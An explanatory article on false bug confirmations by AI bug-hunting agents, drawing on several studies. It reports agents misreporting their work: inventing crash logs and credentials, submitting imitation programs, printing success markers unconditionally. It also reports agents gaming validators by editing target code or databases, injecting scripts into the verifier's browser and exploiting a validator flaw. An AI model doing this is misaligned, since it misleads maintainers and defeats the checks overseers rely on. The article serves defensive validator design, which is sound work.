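# Fabricated and tampered confirmations by bug-hunting AI agents, and independent re-execution

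## How a bug-hunting agent confirms a bug

A bug-hunting agent is a language model that searches a program or application, called the target, for faults. It reads source code, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. Companies and researchers mostly use these agents to find vulnerabilities, which are faults that let an attacker crash a program, read private data or take over a machine. Language models often report bugs that do not exist, so the agents' operators usually want each report to include a proof of concept (PoC). A PoC is an input, script or sequence of steps that triggers the bug when someone runs it.

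An agent's proof of a bug can also be false. Some agents have reported crashes they never saw, and others have changed the target until it failed. A false confirmation is any claimed or accepted proof that does not show a real bug in the unmodified target. The practical questions are how often agents produce false confirmations and what a checking procedure must do to catch them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple setup used at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers start a container, an isolated environment without internet access, that holds the project and its source code. They then give the agent a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and runs the project to test its suspicions, adding debugging code if that helps. It then either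 states that there is no bug or writes a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the bug. Many copies of the agent work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model ranked as most likely to contain bugs.

### One bug, from suspicion to proof

In an invented example, an agent is testing a small C program that opens picture files and prints their captions. Each file begins with a four-byte marker, then two bytes that give the length of the caption, then the caption itself. The agent reads the function that handles captions and notices that it reserves 32 bytes of memory, then copies in however many bytes the length field specifies, without checking that they fit. A file whose length field is set to 40 should make the program write eight bytes past the end of the reserved block. Programmers call this a heap buffer overflow (the heap is the region where a program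 reserves memory while it runs), and an attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes can sometimes take control of the program.

At this stage the agent has only a suspicion. Some earlier function may reject long captions, or the agent may have misread the code.

So the agent writes an input. Its first attempt contains the length and forty letter A's but not the marker, so the program prints an error and exits normally. This isn't evidence against the bug, because the input never reached the caption function. The agent adds the marker, which makes the file 46 bytes, and tries again. Real runs include similar mistakes. In a complete run published by Glazunov and Brand (2024), GPT-4 left out a number that the program expected at the start of the input, got the error "couldn't read string", and corrected the input. The agent has full control over this piece of evidence, which is appropriate because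 an attacker would choose the file too.

Next the agent has to make the fault visible. Memory allocators often hand out slightly more space than a program requested, so eight stray bytes can land where they do no harm, and the program prints its caption as usual. To expose the error, the agent can compile the program with a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that stops the program and prints a report when it makes an error such as an invalid memory access. Clang's *AddressSanitizer*, a common sanitizer for C and C++, also detects the use of memory that a program has already released. It stops the program at the first error with a non-zero exit code, and it typically makes the program run about half as fast.

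The test harness is the code that builds the target, feeds it the file and records what happens. Its settings can make a bug impossible to reach. In 2024, an agent named Big Sleep found one such bug in the database engine SQLite after fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes) had missed it. Google Project Zero (2024) found that the harness in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, did not include the SQLite extension that contained the bug, so no input could have reached it there. The team also fuzzed a suitable build for 150 CPU-hours and still did not find the bug.

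The agent's own build had debug assertions switched on, internal checks that abort the program when a stated condition is false, and what the agent saw was one of these assertions failing. An ordinary release build has no such assertion, and there the same query corrupts memory. OSS-Fuzz's *Glossary* accordingly lists assertions and the sanitizer among the properties that distinguish one build from another. (OSS-Fuzz also uses "fuzz target" for the harness's entry point, whereas "target" here always means the program under search.)

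Writing the harness gives the agent much more control over the evidence. In a setup like Anthropic's, the agent can compile the target, write the harness, choose the command, and edit the source to print debugging information. Human bug hunters routinely do all of this, but the same access makes possible a crash that would never occur in the original program.

On the second run, the picture program stops, and the sanitizer's report gives the type of error, the size of the write and its position relative to the 32-byte block. The report also lists the chain of function calls that led to the write, including the caption function. This report is the success signal, the observation that will count as proof. So far, only the agent has seen it.

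The agent then submits a description of the bug, the 46-byte file, the command and a copy of the sanitizer's report. A language model can write a convincing sanitizer report without running anything, because the format is public and regular. Whether this matters depends on how the validator (the program, second agent or procedure that decides whether to accept the proof) checks the submission. A validator that only reads the submission relies entirely on evidence the agent controls, while one that runs the 46-byte file itself in a clean copy of the target needs only the file from the agent.

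### Why a report needs a proof

Asking a good model whether the bug is real, instead of doing all this, works badly. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor at New York University who also builds attack agents at the company XBOW, used a medical puzzle to explain why in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025.

In the puzzle, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who do not. You test positive. How likely are you to have the disease?

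Imagine a million people. A hundred of them are ill, and the test correctly flags 99. The other 999,900 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,999 people. Of the 10,098 positives, 99 are right. As a formula, by Bayes' theorem:

P(ill | positive) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

The answer is about 1%. The test is as accurate as advertised, but there are so many healthy people that even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than true ones.

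The disease arithmetic also applies to exploitable bugs in a large program. If one function in 10,000 has such a bug, a model that judges each function correctly 99% of the time would report about a hundred false bugs for every real one. The share of reported bugs that are real is called precision, and there are two ways to raise it. One is to search where bugs are more common. If one function in a hundred were faulty, the same model would reach a precision of 50%, which is a reason to rank files before starting. The other is to cut false alarms. At one bug in 10,000, a precision of 90% requires a false-alarm rate of roughly one in 90,000, and a model's opinion alone seems unlikely to achieve that.

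Dolan-Gavitt's numbers, including the vulnerability frequency of one in 10,000, are illustrative rather than measured, but real figures point the same way. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a simple bug-reporting agent on twelve large systems, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. It produced roughly 2,700 candidate reports, from which they extracted 121 genuine new bugs, or about 4.5%. The rest included duplicates as well as non-bugs, so the figure somewhat understates how often the agent was right.

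Sorting so many reports by hand is slow. According to *Stronger with every update* (2026), a post by Google's Chrome security team, triaging one security report used to take 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes more. At that pace, 2,700 reports would take 225 to 1,350 hours of expert time.

A proof of concept replaces opinion with a test that has a far lower false-alarm rate. According to Clang's documentation, AddressSanitizer produces no false alarms. Carlini and colleagues credit it with separating real memory bugs from hallucinated ones, and report that all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox after testing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. That count covers only the bugs they chose to send, and the agent may have first claimed more. A sanitizer report shows that some program made a memory error, but not that the program was the original target.

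### Naptime and the first automatic checks

Fuzzers had long relied on crashes to tell real bugs from noise. Naptime, a framework that Glazunov and Brand of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero presented in June 2024, brought this idea to language-model agents. One of its design principles, "Perfect Verification", was to set up the task so that a machine could check a proposed solution with certainty. The agent had a code browser, a Python interpreter for building inputs, a debugger that ran the target with AddressSanitizer compiled in, and a reporting tool. When the agent reported success, a separate component called the Controller, which would now be called a validator, checked whether the success condition, typically a crash, had been met.

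Automatic checking also made repeated attempts worthwhile, since the system could try a problem many times and keep whichever attempt passed. On the buffer-overflow tests in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper. Under Naptime it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

In a second group of tests, any crash counted as success. Some of the generated programs contained an assertion that failed on certain characters in the input, so, contrary to the designers' intent, a model could pass without triggering the memory bug. When Glazunov and Brand removed the assertion and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score with twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

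Naptime grew into Big Sleep, the agent that found the SQLite bug, and in early 2026 the Chrome team built another agent system to search the wider browser code. Chrome's automated triage now checks each incoming report for a proof of concept and tests reproducible bugs on the affected operating system and browser version. Google reports fixing 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined.

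Glazunov and Brand list no tools for editing the target. Many later agents have a full command line and the target's source code, which makes a runtime check much weaker protection. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) tried such a check on an agent looking for cross-site scripting, a class of web bug that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. Their first validator checked only that a script had run in a browser. Under this check, the agent claimed 111 vulnerabilities, each with a demonstration that appeared to work, but only 10 were real, a precision of 9%.

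### Three kinds of false confirmation, and the honest mistake

In a fabricated confirmation, the reported run or result never occurred, or the proof only imitates the target. Zhao and colleagues found agents that wrote a standalone program mimicking the target's behaviour and offered its output as proof. For the picture reader, such a program would be ten lines long and copy 40 bytes into a 32-byte block. The sanitizer would print a genuine report of the overflow in that program, even though the picture reader had never run.

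In a tampered confirmation, a failure did occur, but only because the agent changed the target, its data or the test environment. An agent that Lyu and colleagues studied could write its script directly into the application's database, which a remote attacker cannot do, and then present the script running on a page as a discovery.

A weakened check is a validator or specification that still passes but no longer tests the property it was meant to test. XBOW's validator for cross-site scripting opened a web address supplied by the agent and watched for a pop-up message. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the developers forgot to check the type of address, and the agent found that it could submit an address beginning with "javascript:". Such an address is itself a small script, so the pop-up appeared without any flaw in the target.

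An agent can also report a false bug by mistake. This can happen even when the agent can run commands and test its own claims, as Dolan-Gavitt shows with a case from his own work. The agent concluded that it had made a server reveal its password file, a list of user accounts that testers often fetch to show that they can read files they should not. Because of a quoting mistake, it had read the password file of its own machine. Quotation marks in a command determine which parts the local machine interprets and which it passes along unchanged, so a quoting mistake can make a command meant for the server run locally.

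In that episode, the command ran and the file was real and unaltered, but the agent misjudged where the file came from. The result is still a false confirmation, and a validator that accepts any password file as proof would let it through. This case differs from the other three in the state of the evidence, which an investigator can establish from logs and files. The agent's motive is much harder to establish. An agent may make up a crash report with no aim beyond producing plausible text, so calling the report fabricated does not show whether the agent was specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal measure of success without achieving what the measure was for.

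## Crashes never observed and proofs that do not touch the target

An agent can fabricate a confirmation in two ways. It can report a run that never happened, or something it never observed during a run. Its evidence can also come from a stand-in for the target, such as a copy of the faulty code or a message that the proof prints by itself.

Suppose the caption bug in the picture reader were not real, because an earlier function rejects long captions. An agent could still fabricate a proof of it in at least five ways, which differ in how much actually runs. It could report a crash without running the program. It could run the program, see it exit normally, and attach a sanitizer report it wrote itself. It could write a small program with the same copying mistake and submit that program's real crash. It could write a test that opens the source file, finds the line that copies the caption,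 and declares the program vulnerable. Or it could write a script that runs the picture reader and then prints "overflow confirmed" regardless of the result.

### Crash output that no run produced

A well-documented example of invented output involves curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. The project used to pay outsiders who reported vulnerabilities through the platform HackerOne. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, the user evilginx (2025) told curl's maintainers that a malicious server could corrupt the program's memory by making two data streams depend on each other.

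The submission looks thorough. It contains code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack and commands for running curl in a debugger. It also includes debugger output that shows a segmentation fault at a precise memory address inside a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame. A segmentation fault occurs when a program touches memory it may not use. One processor register supposedly held eight letter A's, a common sign that an attacker's data has overwritten something.

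curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said a report submitted by evilginx "pushed me over the limit", according to *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities* (2025). heise online's *cURL maintainer* traces his reaction to a report about a function that does not exist in curl, which the AI had apparently hallucinated. A debugger cannot stop inside a function that does not exist, so the reported crash could not have been observed. The submission names curl 8.13.0 as the tested version and presents an overwritten return address as a finding, although it puts the crash under the heading "Expected Output", which might pass for a prediction. The project closed the report as not applicable.

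This was probably the work of a person using a chatbot. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg described a pattern in which people gave a language model some curl code and submitted its output as a vulnerability report. Nobody in that process runs curl, so any crash output in the report has to be invented. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Stenberg announced that reporters would have to disclose any use of AI and that the project would immediately ban anyone who sent "AI slop". He added that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help.

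Stenberg, whose GitHub username is bagder, also keeps a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 36 entries by November 2025. According to its title, one report includes a proof of concept and AddressSanitizer output, so even the standard evidence for a memory bug did not make a report trustworthy. Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) recounts that the reports took far longer to read than to generate, and that the project suspended its rewards from 1 February 2026.

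The reports have improved since then. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, calls the current situation "high quality chaos", and in another post he counted twelve confirmed vulnerabilities with about half of a release cycle left. The 36 listed reports therefore reflect an earlier period, and they mostly show what happens when nobody runs any code.

Agents that can run code also invent results. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company attributes to the Chinese state, used the coding agent Claude Code to break into computer systems. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, including scanning networks, writing exploits and trying stolen passwords, while people approved the main steps.

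Anthropic found that when attackers used Claude, it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Presenting public information as a discovery is an overstatement rather than a fabrication, since the information exists. The credentials are harder to classify, because Claude may have made up a password or may have found a real one that had expired or belonged to another system. Anthropic gives no logs or counts that would show which happened. The campaign also involved intrusions into live networks, so it doesn't provide a rate for bug hunting. Still, an agent with access to real tools, and hours of using them, reported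 results it did not have.

Zhao and colleagues saw a related failure in AnyPoC, their system for proving bug reports. The agent that wrote the proofs sometimes finished early without running its proof correctly. They added a second prompt with instructions to run the proof again and save the logs in a separate folder.

### How often ordinary coding agents submit invalid proofs

The same researchers tested how an ordinary coding agent behaves when it has to prove a bug report that may be wrong. They collected 192 reports on seven systems: Chromium, Firefox, OpenSSL, FFmpeg, SQLite, Wasmtime and Redis. Half came from their own bug-reporting agent, and half were reports other people had filed in the projects' bug trackers. Each half contained 48 reports of real bugs and 48 false reports.

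A false report can be quite plausible. One from the researchers' bug-finding work concerned Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs and is written in Rust. The report accurately described code that copies zero bytes from a null pointer, but wrongly classed this as undefined behaviour, meaning that Rust makes no promise about the result. The rule had changed between two versions of the Rust documentation, and the copy was harmless.

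The researchers tested two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. For each report, the agent got a container with the source code, a built copy of the program, and full command-line access. It could submit a proof or answer that a valid proof was impossible, so it always had an honest option.

Zhao and colleagues then inspected every proof by hand. To count as valid, a proof had to trigger the bug in the real system and leave visible evidence of it. A sanitizer crash would do, and so would two runs whose traces differed. They marked a proof invalid in any of these situations:

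- It was a standalone program that only mimicked the system and never exercised the faulty code.
- It called internal functions, relied on invalid input data or needed an unrealistic setup, although normal use of the public interface could trigger the bug.
- It ran into an error that had nothing to do with the bug.

| Outcome | Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 96 true reports: valid proof | 43 | 47 |
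| 96 true reports: invalid proof | 51 | 40 |
| 96 true reports: agent gave up | 2 | 9 |
| 96 false reports: agent submitted a proof anyway | 92 | 82 |
| 96 false reports: agent correctly rejected the report | 4 | 14 |

Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and Codex failed to reject 85%. Even when the bug was real, about half of the proofs they submitted were invalid.

The table also shows how little information a submitted proof carried. Claude Code submitted one for 94 of the 96 true reports and for 92 of the 96 false ones. In terms of Bayes' theorem, the existence of a proof multiplies the odds that a report is true by

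(94/96) / (92/96) ≈ 1.02

For Codex the factor is 87/82, or about 1.06. If 4.5% of incoming reports describe real new bugs, roughly the share in the AnyPoC campaign, learning that Claude Code had produced a proof for a report would raise the probability that it describes one to about 4.6%. Proofs would therefore give a maintainer almost no help in deciding which reports to accept.

Running the agent again did not help much. The researchers gave Claude Code a second attempt at all 192 reports, which brought its cost per report close to AnyPoC's. At least one of the two attempts produced a valid proof for 56 of the 96 real bugs, up from 43. But the attempts produced 366 proofs in total, and someone would have had to sort through them all.

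These figures cover all false confirmations, only some of which are fabrications. The researchers do not break down the invalid proofs by reason. A standalone imitation of the program is a fabrication, but a proof that calls an internal function of the real program is not, and an unrelated error may have misled the agent. Claude Code's rate of fabrication on false reports is therefore at most 96% and could be much lower.

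The choice of false reports is a smaller worry. AnyPoC had already rejected the 48 false reports written by the researchers' agent, so they might have been unusual. The 48 from the bug trackers were not selected this way, and one agent still submitted proofs for 45 of them and the other for 40. AnyPoC, which adds a separate checking agent, rejected most of the false reports using the same models, so the models were capable of doing better.

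Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models with stronger ones, so these percentages from two early-2026 agents are a poor guide to the rates of current agents.

### Tests that search the source code

An agent can also produce a test that never starts the target. In *FaultLine*, Nitin, Ray and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave agents descriptions of known vulnerabilities and asked for a test that fails while the vulnerability exists and passes once it is fixed. The agents frequently stopped after meeting only some of the requirements. For instance, an agent might write a test that searches the source code for the line responsible for the vulnerability, without building the project or running the faulty code.

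For the picture reader, such a test would search for the line that copies the caption and exit with an error if it found it. The test fails on the vulnerable version, as requested, and passes once a developer has rewritten the line. It would even hold up in a comparison of the old and new versions, although the program was never run on a picture file. The test at least detects whether the old line is still present when the vulnerability is already known, but it is worthless for a suspected bug because it provides no evidence that the line is dangerous.

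Nitin and colleagues told their agent, FaultLine, not to write tests of this kind and not to "simulate" a vulnerability with separate code. While the agent worked, the automatic checks covered only whether the project built and whether the test exited with an error, and a test that only reads source code can pass both. For the stricter final evaluation, the researchers altered every function in the project to print its name when called, ran the test, and looked in the output for the name of a function that the official fix had changed. A test that only reads source code calls none of the project's functions, so it fails this check.

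This check has a gap because the names appear in output that the test can also write to. A test that reads the source code and prints the suspicious line might print the function's name with it. To cover this gap, the researchers inspected every passing test by hand.

Their figures also show that tests that reach the right function are often incorrect. On 100 vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects, FaultLine, using the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced tests that reached a relevant function in 31 cases, but only 16 of these tests were correct. The researchers do not say how many tests merely read the source.

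They also describe a hypothetical test that would run the target and still prove too little. cron-utils, a Java library that interprets schedules, had a flaw that let an attacker run code by hiding it in a malformed schedule. The library copied the bad schedule into an error message and then processed the message as a template, executing any code inside. A test could submit a schedule containing the letters "abcd" and check whether they appeared in the error message. The test would run the faulty function, and the letters would appear in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one. Nothing in the test would be fabricated, but because it injects no code, it would show only that the library repeats its input, not that an attacker can run commands. For this reason the researchers wrote a separate definition of success for each class of vulnerability.

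### Scripts that print their own success message

Many vulnerabilities cause no crash for a sanitizer to report. An attack on a database, for example, can leak data while returning an ordinary-looking page. Some systems therefore ask the agent to write a proof that prints an agreed phrase once it has confirmed the attack's effect. The validator then searches the output for that phrase.

*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Cve2PoC, a system built to turn published vulnerability descriptions into working proofs. One loop repairs the code of a failed proof, and another changes the plan of attack. The agent that writes the code also embeds a success marker, such as VULNERABILITY_TRIGGERED. After running the proof, the validator rejects it if it timed out or crashed with a fatal error. Otherwise, the validator searches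 the output for success markers or for specific evidence, such as confirmation that a file now exists, and can accept a match without consulting a language model. A model judges only the cases that the search leaves unclear.

As described, this procedure would accept a one-line script that prints EXPLOIT_SUCCESS and exits. Liu and colleagues state that a proof should fail on a patched version of the software. They promise a comparison with a patched version, which would expose such a script, but the three checks they describe do not include one.

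Their success rates are therefore hard to interpret. Cve2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 JavaScript vulnerabilities and 54.3% of 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, but a proof counted as successful when the system's own validator accepted it. Three security specialists later rated 100 of the accepted proofs alongside human-written ones for readability, reusability and professionalism, none of which requires the proof to work. When Liu and colleagues removed the language-model judge and relied on keywords alone, the success rate on the JavaScript set fell to 75.2%, and they acknowledge that keyword matching produced both false positives and false negatives. They do not report how many accepted proofs never triggered the vulnerability.

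Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *POC-GYM*, did measure this, on 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. For each attempt, the agent wrote a single Java program that had to print `[VULN]` when the attack succeeded. The agent had instructions to check for a real effect first and not to print the marker blindly. If an attempt failed, the agent received an explanation and tried again, up to ten times.

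The researchers ran the agents under two conditions. In one, the agent also received a suggested path through the code from the point where an attacker's data enters to the "sink", the place where it does harm. The validator then accepted a proof if

accepted = (exit code = 0) and (marker in output) and (sink reached)

The other condition had no suggested path, so the validator dropped the last requirement and accepted any program that exited normally and printed the marker. Afterwards the researchers reran each accepted proof with a tool that records which lines execute, to check whether it had reached the code the benchmark lists as vulnerable.

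Across 338 runs, the validator accepted 116 proofs, of which 65 reached the vulnerable code. With no suggested path and only the marker as a check, 52 of 60 runs passed but only 22 reached the vulnerable code, so 58% of the acceptances were false. With a path and the sink requirement, 64 of 278 runs passed and 43 reached it, so 33% were false. Gezgin and colleagues caution that the agent's instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the sink requirement may not explain the whole difference. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b, all older than the models in the AnyPoC comparison. The gap between passing and reaching the vulnerable code was widest for gpt-oss-20b, which without a path passed on 18 of the 20 vulnerabilities but reached the code on only five.

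Retrying probably makes the problem worse. An agent that fails to trigger the bug can change either its attack or the condition under which it prints the marker. The validator without the sink requirement counts both as progress.

### What the manual review of PoC-Gym found

Gezgin and colleagues inspected the accepted proofs that had missed the vulnerable code. Some missed it because the path suggested to the agent was wrong. For a flaw in how the library Hutool unpacked archives, the suggested path went through code for handling Java's JAR files, so the agent attacked the wrong functions. Other proofs missed the vulnerable code because of what the agent wrote.

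In several types of failure, the proof used a stand-in for the target. plexus-archiver, a Java library for unpacking archives, had a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. One proof demonstrated the flaw in its own unpacking routine, named extractZipWithVulnerability, and never ran the library's routine. The agent does not seem to have been hiding the substitution, because it wrote in a code comment that the method simulates the library's vulnerable logic. Another proof for the same flaw unpacked the archive with Java's standard tools, created a marker file itself, checked that the file existed, and reported success.

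The researchers label a proof "hardcoded" when it supplies the expected outcome directly. Apache Dubbo, a framework that lets programs call one another over a network, had a flaw that let an attacker run script code. One agent wrote its own script engine, called "FakeJS", and made the proof run on it.

Another proof for the Dubbo flaw shows what the researchers call bad validation. It called the real library and checked for a file that a successful attack would have created, but it printed a success message even if the file was missing. In a comment, the agent reasoned that reaching that point in the code could count as a successful demonstration.

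In what the researchers call a "not malicious" failure, the target runs and works as intended. For example, plexus-utils, a library that can run system commands, mishandled quotation marks, which let attackers inject their own commands. The proof used the library's ordinary interface to run a command that creates a file. The file appeared, and the proof printed the marker. But the proof had not injected anything, and a patched version would presumably have created the same file.

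The review also found agents that had stopped reasoning about the flaw. For Apache UIMA, a framework for analysing text, an agent listed a class's functions and called those with names like "unpack" or "extract", trying one combination of arguments after another.

The proofs that use a home-made unpacking routine or script engine are fabricated, and so is the success message that appears even when the check fails. The plexus-utils proof is not fabricated, because the library ran and the file was real. Calling functions at random is crude testing rather than fabrication, and it becomes a false confirmation only if the agent reports success without triggering the flaw.

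Some of the 65 proofs that reached the vulnerable code may also have failed, since a program can run faulty code without triggering the fault. One trace that the researchers present as a successful SQL injection (an attack that smuggles commands into a database query) gives reason for doubt. In the printed excerpt, the test program builds a query as text, reports what the vulnerable query "would be", checks that its own text contains the attack string, and prints the marker. The excerpt doesn't show the program sending any query to a database. In the FaultLine evaluation, about half of the tests that reached a relevant function failed the final manual inspection.

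### When an agent misreads a real result

Suppose an agent runs the picture reader on the 46-byte file but mistypes the file's name. The program can't find the file and exits with error code 1. The agent, expecting a crash, mistakes this error for a crash and reports in good faith that it has confirmed the bug.

When an agent reports a crash that never occurred, it makes sense to separate what it claims to have observed from what it concluded. If it submits the real output, "exit code 1", and wrongly calls it a crash, the observation is genuine and the conclusion is mistaken. If it writes that the sanitizer reported a heap buffer overflow, and the log contains no such line, the observation is fabricated, even if the agent's reasoning shows no sign of an intent to deceive. Calling the first case a fabrication because no crash occurred would make every misreading a fabrication, and the term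 would no longer separate invented evidence from bad judgement.

By this standard, the agent in Dolan-Gavitt's password-file episode made a mistake. So did the agent that used plexus-utils as intended and treated the resulting file as evidence of an attack, if it believed its own report. The Dubbo proof is fabricated because its success message did not depend on anything the target did, even though its author left a sincere-looking explanation.

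All of these reports waste the recipient's time, but mistakes are easier to catch than invented output. A careful reader can see, without running anything, that a log showing exit code 1 and "file not found" contradicts the claim of a crash. Invented output agrees with the claim, so careful reading may not expose it.

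## Changes to the target, its data or the test environment

A crash can be genuine without being evidence of a bug in the program people use. Suppose again that the picture reader has an earlier function that rejects long captions, so the overflow can never happen. An agent with access to the source could delete that check, recompile the program and run it on the 46-byte file. The program would crash, and the sanitizer's report would be accurate, but the bug would exist only in the agent's copy.

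Agents also change things constantly in honest work, so a change alone is not evidence of tampering. A better test is counterfactual: would the failure still occur if someone undid everything the agent had changed, except what an attacker could have changed too? Let T be the original target in its normal environment, A the changes an attacker can make (such as choosing the input file), and B all the agent's other changes. The agent observed a failure with A and B together. The confirmation is tampered if

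fail(T + A + B) = yes, but fail(T + A) = no

In the example, A is the picture file and B is the deleted check. The program rejects the file once the check is restored, so the confirmation is tampered. If the agent had only added a line that prints the caption's length, the overflow would still occur after that line was removed.

Whether a change to the program invalidates a confirmation depends on what counts as the failure. A sanitizer also changes the program, but the failure that matters here is the write of eight bytes past the end of the block, which happens with or without the sanitizer. Without it, the write might do no visible harm.

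If the operator gave the agent a copy with the check already missing, undoing the agent's changes would not stop the crash. The confirmation would still be false, even though the agent had not tampered with anything. To catch this case, T has to be the program as its developers ship it, not the copy the agent received.

Sorting changes into A and B requires a threat model, a statement of who the attacker and victim are and what each can do. Sorting them does not require knowing what the agent intended.

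### Source code, stored data and the browser

The clearest published cases come from web applications. Lyu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 look for cross-site scripting vulnerabilities. In a real attack of this type, the attacker might post a comment containing a script on a discussion site. The site stores the comment without neutralising the script, and a victim's browser runs it when they open the page. The agent found ways to make a script run in the browser while skipping some of these steps.

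The researchers call one class of behaviour "state/source contamination". The source is the application's code, which the agent could edit through its command line. For instance, it could add a file containing a vulnerability that it later "finds", and the vulnerability would disappear if someone removed the file.

State is the data that the application reads as it runs, such as database entries, login sessions and uploaded files. The agent could put its script in this data with a database command on the server or through an internal administrative interface. A remote attacker has access to neither, so these changes belong to B. The script never runs without them.

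A contaminated database is harder to interpret than a contaminated source file, because the application's own code did display the script without neutralising it. If the comment form removes scripts before storing a comment, an attacker can't exploit this weakness, at least through that form. If the form lets scripts through, the vulnerability is real, and the agent could have proved it by posting a comment. The tampered proof would look the same in both cases.

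Another class is "verifier self-injection". The agent controls the software that operates the test browser, so it can insert a script directly into the page that the validator is watching. The application never handles the script, and the same method would work on a site with no vulnerabilities. This comes close to fabrication, but the script did run and the validator did observe it. Because the change is in the browser, someone who inspected only the application's code and database would find nothing wrong.

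Lyu and colleagues report that when the validator checked only whether a script had run, the agent often used its access to the server to change the database or files. They tested only one combination of agent and model, so other agents may tamper more or less often. Removing the agent's access would make it harder for it to reach parts of applications that conventional scanners missed, since reading the source and running commands helped it do so. The researchers instead left the access in place and replayed each proof in a fresh copy of the application.

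### Debug builds and values built by hand

The Ethereum Foundation runs groups of AI agents to find bugs in the software that the Ethereum blockchain network depends on. The agents found that an attacker could remotely trigger a panic in gossipsub, a component that passes messages between computers on the network. A program panics, or stops, when it detects an error it cannot handle. Most of the agents' candidate bugs are less useful. In *The triage is the product*, Baxevanis (2026) describes false positives that the team sees repeatedly, including two kinds in which a failure really occurs during the agent's test.

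In one case, the program panics only in a debug build, a version compiled with extra checks for developers. In Rust, for example, if a counter can hold values from 0 to 255 and the program adds 1 to 255, a debug build normally stops with a panic, while a release build wraps the value around to 0 and continues. If the agent reports that an attacker can crash the program, a reviewer can refute the claim by rebuilding the program as its developers ship it and running the test again.

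A failed check in a debug build can also point to a real bug, as it did with the SQLite bug that Big Sleep found. A wrapped counter might cause harm, for example by letting a later check pass when it should fail, but that would be a different bug, and the panic would not prove it.

The other false positive involves an internal value that the agent builds by hand and that no real input could produce. For the picture reader, the agent might write a test program that calls the unmodified caption function directly with a length of 40. The function overflows, but an attacker can only supply a file, and the earlier check rejects any file with that length, so no file can trigger the overflow. The bug could be real if the caption function belonged to a public library, because other programs might call it without the check.

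Neither case requires intent to deceive. Developers routinely use debug builds because they expose mistakes early, and they build internal values by hand because that is quicker than preparing a complete input. Zhao and colleagues note that when coding agents write tests to reproduce reported issues, the tests generally rely on internal functions and developers' test harnesses. Such tests are useful for checking a fix, but they don't show that the bug can occur in realistic use. An agent may be following normal testing practice in a setting with a different standard of proof.

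The agent may also be wrong about what an attacker can reach. Baxevanis's list of typical agent errors includes call chains that only look reachable, although it also includes gaming the success check. He likens both false positives to a test that passes because it doesn't check anything. He publishes no counts or logs, so his account shows that these cases recur but not why.

Ordinary fuzzing also produces false crashes like these. Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen uses language models to write test harnesses, and a harness can call a function with values that the rest of the project would never pass to it. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) proposes two remedies. Before writing the harness, an agent works out what constraints the function's inputs and state must satisfy. After a crash, another agent examines the function's callers to decide whether the crash could occur when the project runs from its normal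 entry point. The second remedy in effect applies the counterfactual test to a harness, although a language model judges the result.

Public evidence of agents deliberately editing C or C++ code, or its harness, to force a crash is scarce. Zhao and colleagues, discussing large systems such as Firefox and FFmpeg, emphasise proofs that do not work and execution traces that the agent invented. This scarcity is only weak evidence that such edits are rare, because a team that reruns each proof on its own build sees the proof fail and may never learn that the agent had edited its copy.

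### Disabled protections and invented conditions

An agent can also switch off a defence without changing the code. Repeating the attack with the defence back on shows whether it works only when the defence is off. Even if it does, the attack could still affect users who run the software with unusual settings.

According to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program FAQ*, Mozilla supports any Firefox setting that is on the browser's preferences page or is on by default in a current version, including test versions. It typically does not support changes that users can make only in about:config, a page of advanced settings, or through a non-standard configuration of the operating system. Mozilla may still rate a bug that needs such a change as highly severe, but it usually pays a reduced reward or none. A failure under an unsupported setting can therefore be a real bug that affects few people. The agent's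 confirmation is false if it presents the failure as affecting the default configuration.

Some AI-written reports depend on conditions that nobody has shown to exist. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* gives the example of a web application that serves files from a public folder. If that folder contained a link to the system's password file, an attacker might be able to read the password file. In another example, the attacker already has the secret key the server uses to sign cookies. If an agent created the link in the first example itself and then downloaded the password file, its proof would be tampered. If it only wrote "if such a link exists", it would be stating an assumption, which the maintainer can reject without running anything.

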